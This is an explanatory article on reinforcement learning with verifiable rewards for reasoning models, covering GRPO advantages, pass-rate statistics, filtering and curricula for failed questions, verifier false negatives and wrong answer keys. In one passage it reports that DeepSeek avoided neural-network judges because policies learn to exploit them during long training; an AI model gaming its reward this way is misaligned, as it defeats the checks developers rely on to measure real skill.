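# Training reasoning models on the questions they fail: selection, curricula and unsolvable items

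## What does it mean to train a model on the questions it fails?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a computer program can check. The model attempts each question many times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the right ones more likely. Most open reasoning models now depend on this method. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic answer checking, traces the name to Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024. It credits the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025.

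Developers increasingly choose training questions by looking at what the model gets wrong. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent methods that use a model's success rate on each question to decide which questions to repeat, drop, reweight or give extra effort. A recorded failure can mean several quite different things, and whether these methods are sensible depends on which one applies.

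### One training step

Take a bag that holds 12 red balls and 24 blue ones. What is the probability that a ball drawn at random is red? The problem statement and its reference answer, 1/3, together make up one question. (In programming, a set of tests takes the place of the reference answer, and for coding agents the usual word is task.)

The model being trained, in its current state, is called the policy. It reads the question and writes out its reasoning, ending with a final answer in a marked place such as a box. Each attempt is called a rollout. Because the policy picks its words partly at random, two rollouts on the same question will differ and may end in different answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports using 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of 512 rollouts. Each rollout was limited to 32,768 tokens (word fragments), a limit the developers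 later doubled.

A program called the verifier then sets the reward by comparing the answer in the box with the reference answer. If the reference is 1/3, a rollout that ends in 1/3 gets a reward of 1, and one that ends in 1/2 gets 0. The reasoning above the box does not affect this reward. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes rule-based verifiers, the common type for mathematics, as large collections of hand-written rules for deciding when two answers are equivalent. DeepSeek-AI added a second reward for following the required format. It avoided using a neural network as a judge for reasoning questions because it had seen that policies learn to exploit such judges in long training runs.

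Suppose that 6 of the 16 rollouts end in 1/3. DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each rollout against the average of its group, so those six score above average and the other ten below. The update shifts the model's parameters slightly, making the word choices in the six more probable and those in the ten less so. The updated model then attempts the next 32 questions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model and learned only this way, without copying worked solutions. Over 10,400 steps, its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

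This loop doesn't require a teacher, but many methods for dealing with failed questions use one. A teacher is a stronger model that developers use to screen questions, write reference answers or supply worked solutions.

### Sorting a pool of questions

The pass rate of a question, written p, is the probability that one rollout by a given model earns the reward. It can only be estimated from a sample of rollouts. Six successes in sixteen rollouts give an estimate of 0.375, but another sixteen by the same model might give 0.25 or 0.5.

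A related measure, pass@k, records whether at least one of k rollouts on a question earns the reward. Over a set of questions, it is the share with at least one such rollout. If the rollouts are independent, a question with pass rate p has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of at least one success. At a pass rate of 1%, that chance is about 15% in 16 attempts and 47% in 64. The model therefore fails all 64 attempts about 53% of the time, even though it can solve the question.

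Given a number of attempts at each question in a pool, a model always solves some questions, sometimes solves others and never solves the rest. A set of rollouts that contains both rewarded and unrewarded attempts is a mixed group. The share of questions never solved varies a good deal with the model and the pool. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 64 attempts at each of 2,000 competition problems and found that it never solved 147 of them, about 7%. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, looked only at questions that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. For three small models, each with its own question set, between 23.5% and 47.2% of these hard questions earned no reward in at least one of three training runs. They use "unlearnable" for a different group, questions that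 occasionally earn a reward but on which the model still hardly improves.

### Why failures are attractive

A question that the policy always solves is close to useless for GRPO. All sixteen rollouts earn 1, so none differs from the average and the update learns nothing from them, but generating them still takes computer time. Even with the small 1.7-billion-parameter model, one run of 1,200 steps took Zhu and Han about 90 hours on eight GPUs. Good reference answers are scarce too. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, name the shortage of experts as a reason why errors in them are unavoidable. It is therefore natural to use the limited computer time and reference answers on questions the model cannot yet solve.

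A question that scores sixteen zeros gives the algorithm as little information as one that scores sixteen ones. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) explains that RLVR reinforces reasoning that led to correct solutions, so a model can learn only from problems it can already solve to some extent. Without modification, the method therefore tends to stall on questions at the edge of the model's ability.

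Choosing examples by difficulty is much older than RLVR, and the older advice was to begin with the easy ones. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues gave the idea its name in machine learning in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). They drew on animal training, where B. F. Skinner and others built up a behaviour in small steps, and on Jeffrey Elman's 1993 experiments, in which a network learned a simple grammar after "starting small". They defined a curriculum as a sequence of weightings of the training examples. The first weightings favour easy examples, and the weights of the rest then rise until the learner trains on the full mixture.

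Bengio and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It did best when it spent the first half of its training time on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. A network that saw both sets mixed together from the start did worse, so the extra examples alone could not explain the gain. Another of their experiments is more relevant to failed questions. A simple classifier's error rate fell from 17.1% to 16.3% when they removed the "difficult" training points, which in that experiment meant points whose labels even the best possible classifier would get wrong. The word "difficult" could therefore already refer in 2009 both to examples a model could learn more from and to examples with something wrong with them.

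Later work has not supported easy-first ordering as a general rule. *When Do Curricula Work* found only marginal benefits on standard benchmarks, where random order did as well or better, but a real benefit when training time was short or the data noisy. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) notes that in some studies the best order ran from hard to easy. The 2009 idea that has lasted best is Bengio and colleagues' closing suggestion that a learner concentrate on examples near the frontier of its abilities, "neither too easy nor too hard". Much of the current work on selecting questions for RLVR is an attempt to find that frontier by counting the model's successes on each question.

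### What can lie behind a recorded failure

A zero in the training log means only that the verifier did not find the reference answer, or that the program failed the tests. This can happen for at least five different reasons.

The policy may lack the ability to solve the question. The bag question is easy for current models, but a small policy can fail every time on a competition problem that requires an unfamiliar trick. Lack of ability was probably the main cause of failure in Zhu and Han's pool, since a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, reached the reference answer on 136 of the 147 problems that Qwen3-1.7B never solved. However, their pool was cleaner than most because they had already removed every problem whose published solution failed the verifier.

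A model may fail a question because its attempt hits the length limit. A rollout might list all 36 balls, count them, start again and reach the limit before it writes 1/3 in the box. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the open reasoning model Skywork-OR1, reports that a limit of 8,000 tokens cut off about 40% of rollouts at the start of training. These rollouts typically earned 0, even if they would have ended correctly. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a widely copied variant of GRPO, warns that this penalizes sound reasoning for its length alone, and reports steadier training with truncated rollouts left out of the update. The effect of the limit depends on the model and the material. Chakma and colleagues raised it from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens for a very small model on school-competition problems. The share of truncated answers fell from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the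 list of hard questions changed no more than it did between two runs with the same limit.

A third cause is a false negative, where the verifier rejects a correct answer. For example, the policy counts 12 red balls among 36 and answers 12/36, but the verifier marks this wrong because the reference answer is 1/3. Xin (2026) cites this same pair in *Where the Verifier Fails*. Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four common verifier set-ups, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In the default set-up of one popular library, most of the false negatives came from stray spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer.

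Real models do not produce those variants at equal rates, so Xin's figures give no estimate of how many correct responses go unrewarded in training. *TinyV* (2025) comes closer, reporting that 38.5% of the model responses that one rule-based verifier had marked wrong on a large mathematics dataset were correct. That is a share of rejected responses, and a question with one wrongly rejected response may have other correct responses that the verifier accepted. But the errors seem to cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 among the verifier's failures on eight rollouts of the same question, though part of this may reflect the question's difficulty. If a policy always leaves its fractions unreduced, for example, the verifier can reject all sixteen rollouts for that reason.

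The reference answer may itself be wrong, for example because someone divided red balls by blue balls and entered 1/2 in the answer key. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes this error from a flawed verifier, which is useful in practice because a better program for comparing answers cannot repair a bad key. Yang and colleagues call a wrong label inactive if the policy never produces it and active if it does. If no rollout ends in 1/2, the question looks impossibly hard. If three of sixteen do, those three are rewarded as false positives, and the question looks like a hard one that the policy is starting to solve. Their formal definition of an inactive label requires a probability of zero, but a language model gives almost any answer some tiny probability, so in training the distinction depends on whether the wrong answer appears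 among the rollouts.

Finally, the question itself may be flawed. If a copying error removes the number of blue balls, the remaining information does not determine an answer. If the question asks for the probability that two drawn balls are both red, but does not say whether the first ball is put back, then 1/9 and 11/105 are both defensible and the answer key will list at most one. Formal mathematics has similar flaws. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five theorem-proving benchmarks that found statements that cannot be proved as written.

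Here, a question is defective if its statement is unanswerable or underspecified, or if its reference answer or tests are wrong. A question is sound if the model fails it only because the model lacks the ability, runs out of room to answer, or gives a correct answer that an overly strict comparison rejects.

### Three meanings of "unsolvable"

Researchers use the word "unsolvable" for at least three conditions, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

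"Unsolvable" most commonly means that a particular model failed a question in a fixed number of attempts. Zhu and Han call a problem N-unsolvable if a given policy finds no correct solution in N independent rollouts, with N set at 64. Sundaram and colleagues define their hard problems as those with no success in 128 attempts. Which questions qualify under either definition depends on the model, the number of attempts, the length limit and the verifier. Chakma and colleagues, for example, had 218 questions on which at least one of five training runs had recorded no reward. When the model later made 128 attempts at each question, it solved 116 of them at least once. "Never solved in 64 attempts by this model" is therefore a more accurate label than "unsolvable", though a clumsier one.

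The teacher may also fail to solve a question. Zhu and Han dropped the 11 of their 147 problems that their teacher did not solve. A teacher's failure is stronger evidence of a defect in the question than a small policy's failure, since the teacher is less likely to lack the ability. It is still only a record of attempts, and any of the causes listed above, including a bad answer key, can produce it.

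The remaining sense is that the question has no valid answer. This is true no matter who attempts it, and no amount of sampling can establish it, so someone has to examine the question's statement.

None of these conditions can substitute for another. The bag question with 1/2 in its key has a valid answer that any competent teacher will find, but the verifier will mark it wrong every time. The bag question with its blue balls missing has no valid answer, but if its key is 1/2, a policy that guesses even odds will collect the reward, and the log will list the question as sometimes solved. Discarding every question that neither policy nor teacher solves would therefore remove some sound questions and keep some defective ones.

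## Which failed questions produce a learning signal?

A question the policy usually fails can produce a learning signal only if an occasional rollout succeeds. The strength of that signal depends on how GRPO turns rewards into an update.

### What one success is worth

The number that steers the update is called the advantage. For each rollout, GRPO takes the reward, subtracts the average reward of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ:

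advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The sign of the advantage sets the direction of the update, and its size sets how hard the update pushes.

Suppose a small policy attempts the bag question eight times, and only one rollout reaches the correct answer, 1/3. The group's mean reward is 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, about +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, about −0.38. If four of the eight had succeeded, each success would get +1 and each failure −1, so a rare success is reinforced much more strongly than a common one.

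If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the group mean of zero, so all eight advantages are zero and the policy doesn't move.

### How often a group is mixed

The chance of a mixed group follows from the pass rate. If the rollouts are independent, all G of them succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. What remains is the chance of a mixed group:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

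| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

With groups of eight rollouts, a question with a 1% pass rate yields a mixed group (one with both correct and incorrect answers) about once every 13 groups, or 104 rollouts. At a 0.1% pass rate, it takes about a thousand rollouts. Larger groups do not reduce these numbers, because doubling the group size from 8 to 16 nearly doubles the chance of a mixed group on a very hard question but also doubles the rollouts per group.

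In practice, many groups are uniform. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to the recorded success rates of the 215,608 problems in Big-Math and found that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, found that uniform groups made up roughly 30% to 99% of each batch during training. The share was high at the start of one run because the model solved fewer than 5% of the problems, and it rose towards the end of another because the model by then solved many problems every time.

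Even a mixed group reinforces only the solutions it contains. If a question has a common correct method and a rare one, eight rollouts may include the common method and miss the rare one, and the update can then make the rare method less likely. To counter this, *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the updates from groups with many successes. With groups of eight, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%.

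### Why theory favours middling pass rates

If a question's reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the model's pass rate is p, the reward's variance is p(1 − p). The variance peaks at 0.25 when the pass rate is 50%. It falls to 0.09 at a pass rate of 10% and about 0.01 at 1%, and it is zero at 0% and 100%.

Bay and Yearick show that this spread scales the update. GRPO's update for a question is exactly the group's standard deviation multiplied by a difference in direction, which is the average direction in which the successful rollouts would move the model's parameters minus the average direction for the failed ones. With k successes among G rollouts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G, which is 0.331 for one success in eight and 0.5 for four in eight. If the difference in direction is equally large in both cases, one success in eight produces about two thirds of the update that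 four in eight would.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which triples the update from one success in eight attempts but only doubles the update from an even split. A variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") omits the division, so its update shrinks in proportion to the variance, and one success in eight produces only 44% of the update from an even split.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the division as making "nearly-unanimous groups louder" and presents it as a bias in favour of very easy and very hard questions. That is true of the single odd rollout, whose advantage is 2.65, compared with 1 in an even split, but it overstates the effect on the group as a whole, because an even split still moves the model further.

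The boost also does little for the hardest questions, because it applies only when a group is mixed, with both correct and incorrect answers. Bay and Yearick's formula implies that, for groups of eight, the average update at a 1% pass rate is about one eighteenth of that at 50%. Without the division, it would be about one twenty-fifth. Most of the gap in both cases comes from the shortage of mixed groups. Bay and Yearick calculate that a question with a 50% pass rate needs 11 rollouts to produce 95% of the average update that a very large group would give, while one with a 5% pass rate needs 69.

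Small groups also lead GRPO to underestimate the advantage of a rare success. At a true pass rate of 1%, a success lies about 9.9 standard deviations above the true average reward, but in a group of eight, no rollout can lie more than 2.65 standard deviations above the group's average. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, among groups with both correct and incorrect answers, GRPO underestimates the advantage of correct answers to hard questions and overestimates it for easy ones, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error.

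Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, give another argument for middling pass rates. They consider the best policy that training could reach under a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the starting policy. They then compare the two policies on each question using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart they are. At a pass rate p of 0 or 1 the divergence is zero, because no attempt is better than any other and any change would only add to the penalty. For pass rates in between, they derive a lower bound of p(1 − p) / (2β²), which is largest when p is one half.

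The paper states this result for any β, but the proof assumes that 1/β is small, meaning that the penalty on drift is heavy. Many reasoning runs use a light penalty, and *DAPO* removes it. With β at 0.1 and a pass rate of one half, the supposed minimum distance is 12.5, but the paper's exact expression gives about 4.3. At the same β, that expression peaks at a pass rate near 10%, so by this measure a fairly hard question can be more useful than a middling one. However, the distance measures how far the policy could eventually move and is a poor guide to what a single step will achieve. The size of the update is the better theoretical argument for middling pass rates.

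### Filtering questions during training

The experiments by Bae and colleagues are more persuasive than their bound. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 1,100 worked solutions. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model attempted each candidate question 16 times, and the question entered the batch only if its measured pass rate fell between two limits. They kept testing questions until 16 qualified. The pass rates came from the current model, so a question that was too hard at one step could qualify later.

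The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 20.2 before reinforcement learning.

| Questions kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All questions (plain GRPO) | 26.3 |
| Pass rate above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9 |
| Only the easy end or only the hard end dropped (six versions) | 23.8 to 25.9 |
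| Chosen before training, limits of 0.2 and 0.8 (four versions) | 26.3 to 28.4 |

Dropping the easiest and hardest questions helped, and filtering with the current policy beat filtering once in advance. The advance filters used pass rates from the starting model or a stronger 7-billion-parameter model, and those rates went out of date as the policy improved. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, keeping only questions with pass rates from 0.3 to 0.7 raised the average score from 39.6 to 41.8. The "up to +12%" gain in the paper's abstract matches the improvement on the AMC, a school competition, over the model before any reinforcement learning. The AMC gain over plain GRPO was about 5 points.

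Removing only the all-failed groups lowered the average from 26.3 to 24.9, although in theory such groups have no effect on the policy. Some of this drop may be noise, since the AIME test has 30 problems and a single problem moves that score by 3.3 points. The reward may also have contributed. Bae and colleagues added points for following the format and keeping to English, so sixteen wrong answers could still earn slightly different totals. Dividing by the standard deviation would then turn those differences into advantages of ordinary size. If so, part of the benefit of filtering may have come from removing groups in which the policy was learning only about format and language.

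The best filter also excluded questions the model rarely solved. With 16 rollouts, success-rate limits of 0.3 and 0.7 admit only questions with 5 to 11 successes. A question solved once in 16 attempts produces an update, but this filter excludes it until the policy has improved.

The filter in *DAPO*, called dynamic sampling, is more lenient. It discards only the groups in which every rollout fails or every rollout succeeds, then draws more questions until the batch is full. Each batch had 512 questions with 16 rollouts per question. *DAPO* added its changes to GRPO one at a time, and dynamic sampling, the last, produced the largest gain, raising the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50. The size of each gain might have been different if the changes had been added in another order.

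Discarding a group wastes the rollouts already generated for it. For a pool like Big-Math, where 44% of groups of eight are uniform, filling a batch takes about 1.8 times as many rollouts as the batch contains. If every question had a pass rate of 1%, it would take about 13 times as many. *DAPO* reports that total training time was hardly affected, because the system already had to wait for the longest responses, so generating extra rollouts alongside them added little time, and because the model needed fewer steps.

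Le and colleagues counted rollouts instead of hours, and dynamic sampling looked much worse. It and a related filter used three to five times as many rollouts as GRPO for the same number of updates. With the number of rollouts held equal, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with dynamic sampling scored 12.1% on AIME 2024, against 28.3% with plain GRPO. That comparison put dynamic sampling at a disadvantage by giving it far fewer updates, but even with the full number it reached only 27.1%. Whether the filter is worth using therefore depends on how many questions in the pool the model can already sometimes solve, and on whether a developer is short of time or computing power.

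Another approach, which takes less compute, is to reuse questions that recently gave mixed groups. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores these questions and mixes them with fresh ones, generating new rollouts each time. This sharply reduced the number of uniform groups and sped up early learning, but final accuracy was about the same as without replay.

### Can a group of failures teach anything?

All these filters discard all-failed groups, but the failures show what the policy produces when it can't answer a question. The obvious way to use this information is to give every failed rollout a negative advantage. However, this only makes those rollouts less likely, and the probability they lose may go to something equally wrong.

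Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for failures that are more useful for training than others. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on the same 1,024 questions, with eight rollouts per question in each step. They then resumed training from the step at which the most questions went from unsolved to solved, using fresh random sampling. This let them compare failed rollouts on questions the policy soon solved with those on questions it still did not solve.

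Entropy measures how widely a language model spreads probability across possible next tokens. It is near zero when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. Failed rollouts had higher entropy near the beginning on questions that the policy was about to solve. On the other questions, the policy settled into a narrow line of reasoning sooner. Later in the response, the two groups of rollouts looked alike.

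Zhu and colleagues turn this into a score by converting each token's entropy H into e^H, roughly the number of plausible next tokens. They divide the average of e^H over the first fifth of the response by its average over the whole response. A score above 1 means that uncertainty is higher at the start than over the response as a whole.

Their training method, negative-augmented policy optimization (NAPO), applies GRPO to mixed groups and uses the score only when every rollout has failed. It rescales the scores within the group so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then sets each rollout's advantage to the negative of its rescaled score. For example, failures with scores of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5 would receive advantages of 0, −0.33 and −1.

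The attempt that looks closest to success thus gets the largest penalty, which seems backwards. Zhu and colleagues justify this by how easily the policy can change. A penalty barely alters the probabilities when one next token already has nearly all of the probability. When several continuations are plausible, penalizing one makes the others more likely, and one of those may lead to the answer.

| Test and measure | Before training | GRPO | NAPO |
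|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 8.6% | 28.3% | 29.9% |
| AIME 2024, pass@256 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 3.1% | 13.5% | 12.2% |
| AIME 2025, pass@256 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% |

With 256 attempts per problem, NAPO solved three more of the 30 problems than GRPO on AIME 2024 and two more on AIME 2025. On AIME 2024, GRPO had left the model able to solve fewer problems than before training, and NAPO reversed that loss. But success on a single attempt hardly changed on AIME 2024 and fell slightly on AIME 2025. NAPO adds only about 0.4 seconds per training step because it needs no extra rollouts.

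In their most useful control, Zhu and colleagues gave every rollout in an all-failed group a flat advantage of −0.1 and kept everything else the same. On pass@256, NAPO beat this version by 17.5 points on AIME 2024 and 8.3 points on AIME 2025. That would put the flat penalty below plain GRPO on both tests, so penalizing all failures equally seems to be worse than ignoring them. A flat penalty of −1 did even worse.

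The evidence that early entropy identifies failures close to success is weaker. In one of the continued runs, 120 training questions went from unsolved to solved, but 116 went from solved to unsolved. A model with a 1% pass rate on a question can easily fail every attempt at one checkpoint and succeed at the next by luck, so many of the 120 may not reflect learning. The signal is also weak in programming, where Zhu and colleagues repeated the analysis with another model. When a question that was soon solved is randomly paired with one that was not, the first has the higher early-entropy score about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, NAPO raised pass@256 from 33.3% to 37.8% on AIME 2024 but lowered it from 20.0% to 13.3% on AIME 2025.

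Le and colleagues also use entropy to learn from uniform groups, but their method, RL-ZVP, assigns penalties in nearly the opposite way. In an all-failed group, it penalises each token in proportion to how far its entropy falls below the highest in the same response, so a token that the policy chose with near certainty gets a large penalty and the most uncertain token gets none. This is meant to protect the points where the policy might branch off towards a better solution. In an all-correct group, it rewards each token in proportion to its entropy.

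RL-ZVP raised average accuracy over GRPO by 2.8 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 5.2 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains combine the effects of learning from groups in which every answer failed and groups in which every answer was correct. Le and colleagues tested the effects separately with the smaller model on three benchmarks, where GRPO averaged 46.8% and the full method 49.9%. When the method learned from all-failed groups but not from all-correct ones, the average was 47.3%, only half a point above GRPO. With flat rewards and penalties in place of the entropy weights, it was 46.9%. The gain disappeared when the overall strength of the rewards and penalties was half the best setting, and at three times the best setting the model did worse than with GRPO.

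Both teams find that flat penalties do not help, but they disagree about how to vary them. NAPO penalizes a whole response more when its opening was uncertain, while RL-ZVP penalizes uncertain tokens less. The two rules are not strictly incompatible, since NAPO ranks responses within a group and RL-ZVP ranks tokens within a response. The teams also used different models and training questions, so their gains over GRPO do not show which rule is better.

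A model can also learn by retrying a question with its failed attempt in view. In *Learning from Failures*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) show the policy a question together with its own earlier response, and reward it for producing a correct answer. Under this method, failures differ in value even without a measure of entropy, because a response with a slip in the last line is easier to repair than one that was wrong from the start. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 64.4%, against 61.1% for GRPO with 16 rollouts per question. But Ren and colleagues prefer to replay questions with intermediate pass rates, so their result is weak evidence about questions that the policy never solves. For those, other methods add a hint, such as part of a worked solution, so that some rollouts succeed and ordinary GRPO can compare them with the failed ones.

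Learning from groups in which every rollout fails is risky when the answer key is wrong. A method that penalizes failures will push the policy away from correct solutions that were marked wrong, while plain GRPO produces no update from such a group.

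## How reliably can a question be labelled as unsolved?

Eight failed attempts out of eight give only an imprecise estimate of a policy's pass rate on a question. The true rate may be zero, but it may also be 5% or 20%.

A question with pass rate p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the highest pass rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures:

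95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails a question n times in a row, the upper bound on its pass rate is the rate at which n straight failures would happen one time in twenty. For large n, this bound is close to 3/n.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on pass rate | Chance of this at a 5% pass rate | Chance of this at a 1% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 66% | 92% |
| 16 | 17% | 44% | 85% |
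| 64 | 4.6% | 3.8% | 53% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 28% |
| 512 | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 0.6% |

Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attempts at a single question, and the bound still applies only to the model, length limit and verifier used in those attempts.

If a model solves a question 20% of the time, it will fail all eight attempts about 17% of the time (0.8^8), which puts the question in the "hard" set. Suppose a pool contains 400 such questions and 100 that the model cannot solve at all. Eight attempts at each would put about 167 questions in the hard set, 67 of them through bad luck. With eight fresh attempts, the same model would solve about 56 of those 67 at least once. A developer who had trained the model in between could easily mistake these successes for progress.

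### Agreement between repeated measurements

Chakma and colleagues studied how much this error matters, using the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1,023 problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. They counted a question as hard if the model's measured pass rate was at most 10%. They asked how similar two sets of hard questions would be if the same model attempted every question afresh for each set. They measured agreement as the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

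With eight rollouts per question, a question counts as hard if no rollout succeeds, and the predicted agreement between two sets of hard questions is only 0.63. With 16 rollouts, it is 0.73. If each set has 100 questions, about 77 appear in both sets with eight rollouts and about 84 with 16.

The prediction starts from the probability q that one measurement labels a given question hard. The question is in both sets with probability q² and in at least one with probability 2q − q². The predicted agreement is the sum of q² over the pool divided by the sum of 2q − q². With eight rollouts, a question with a 20% pass rate has a q of 0.17, so it is in at least one set 31% of the time but in both only 3% of the time. At a 1% pass rate, q is 0.92 and the question is in both sets 85% of the time. The number of rollouts a pool needs therefore depends on how many of its questions lie near the cutoff.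 Chakma and colleagues estimated the spread of true pass rates from 128 rollouts per question, correcting for the noise in those rollouts.

For this model and pool, an agreement of 0.80 takes about 40 rollouts per question, 0.90 takes 242 and 0.95 takes 2,111. The last two figures are projections beyond the 128 rollouts used to fit the calculation. To test it, Chakma and colleagues fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 rollouts before generating 212,784 new responses. Agreement was 0.845 and 0.874, in each case about 0.03 higher than predicted but within the stated range, so 242 may be slightly too many. Even so, 242 rollouts for each of 1,023 questions would total about 248,000, more than twice the roughly 98,000 used in 12 passes of training with eight rollouts per question.

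Extra rollouts can slightly reduce agreement. Predicted agreement is 0.74 with 10 rollouts but 0.72 with 19. One success in 10 rollouts is exactly at the 10% cutoff. With 19 rollouts, the limit is still one success, because two would be 10.5%, so the effective cutoff drops to about 5%. The number of rollouts and the cutoff therefore have to be chosen together.

Sampling alone reproduces about 81% of the disagreement between training runs over which questions are hard. At 32 rollouts per question, the hard sets of separately trained models agreed at 0.751, while those from two measurements of a single unchanged model agreed at 0.798.

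### Combining several runs

Chen and colleagues trained each model three times to reduce the noise. They called a question unlearnable if at least one attempt at it received a reward during training but the final policy solved it in fewer than 10% of 32 attempts, and they kept only the questions that met this definition in all three runs.

Chakma and colleagues applied the same approach to five runs. They began with 292 questions that one fixed model had solved in at most 10% of 128 attempts, and varied only how they treated questions without a reward. Dropping the questions that had no reward in a single run left 145 to 150, depending on the run. Dropping a question if at least one of the five runs had recorded no reward for it, as Chen and colleagues' rule requires, left 74. Dropping it only if all five had recorded none left 228.

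The "any run" rule becomes stricter with each added run. A question with a steady 1% pass rate and 96 attempts per run earns a reward in a single run about 62% of the time, but in all five runs only about 9% of the time. Requiring a low score in every run has a similar effect near the cutoff. A question with an 8% pass rate scores below 10% in a single test of 32 attempts about 75% of the time, but in all five tests only 24% of the time. Adding runs therefore removes questions at both ends of the pass-rate range, and with enough runs almost none would remain.

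The 218 questions that the "any run" rule dropped include the 116 that the model later solved at least once in 128 attempts. The other 102 could still have pass rates of up to 2.3%. The reverse also happened by chance, as nine of the 74 remaining questions had earned a reward in every training run but none in the 128 attempts. Chen and colleagues' own count of unrewarded hard questions also uses the "any run" rule, so further runs could only have raised it.

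### Spending a fixed number of rollouts

With 128 rollouts per question, a developer can compute a single pass rate from all 128, or split them into four blocks of 32 and require a low pass rate in each. Chakma and colleagues compared the two methods on a fixed model, with the same effective cutoff of 9.4%. Agreement was 0.877 with the single pass rate and 0.791 with the four blocks. Splitting the rollouts loses information because a block with three successes and a block with none are both labelled "hard" before the blocks are combined. Studying the effects of training still requires several training runs, since sampling one model more deeply cannot show how another run would have turned out.

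Giving every question the same number of rollouts is also wasteful. If a question's true pass rate were 10%, it would get five or more successes in its first eight attempts only about once in 2,300 tries, so a question with that record needs no further testing. *SPEED-RL* (2025) uses a two-stage design during training: it screens each question with four to eight rollouts and generates the rest only for questions that look useful. A developer who wants to establish which questions are unsolved should instead use the remaining rollouts on the questions that failed the screen, because a question with a 20% pass rate has a 41% chance of no successes in four rollouts.

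*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses many more attempts. It allows up to 256 with each of three random seeds, records when the first correct answer appears, and averages the three positions. If all 768 attempts fail, the upper bound on the pass rate is about 0.4%, which is strong evidence for labelling the question unsolved. For questions that the model does solve, the position of the first success is a noisy guide to the pass rate. At a 5% pass rate, the first success comes at attempt 20 on average, but it comes within eight attempts 34% of the time and after the thirty-second 19% of the time. Counting successes over all the attempts would be far more precise, but it would take more compute than stopping at the first one.

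Unreliable labels may do less harm in training than in claims about particular questions. Chakma and colleagues trained five models with each of two versions of the hard set removed. Removing one version eliminated 5.0% of the usable training signal and removing the other eliminated 27.6%, yet accuracy on new problems differed by less than one point. The experiment was too small to detect a difference that small, so whether it matters which version is removed remains unknown.

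### When the length limit creates the zeros

More rollouts do not help if nearly all of them are cut off by the token limit. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model, given logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, hit a 4,096-token limit in 90% of its responses to hard problems and 25% of those to easy ones. In a test described in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 512 tokens cut the share of truncated responses from 59.2% to 3.0% and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 92.0%. Doubling the limit again to 1,024 tokens raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

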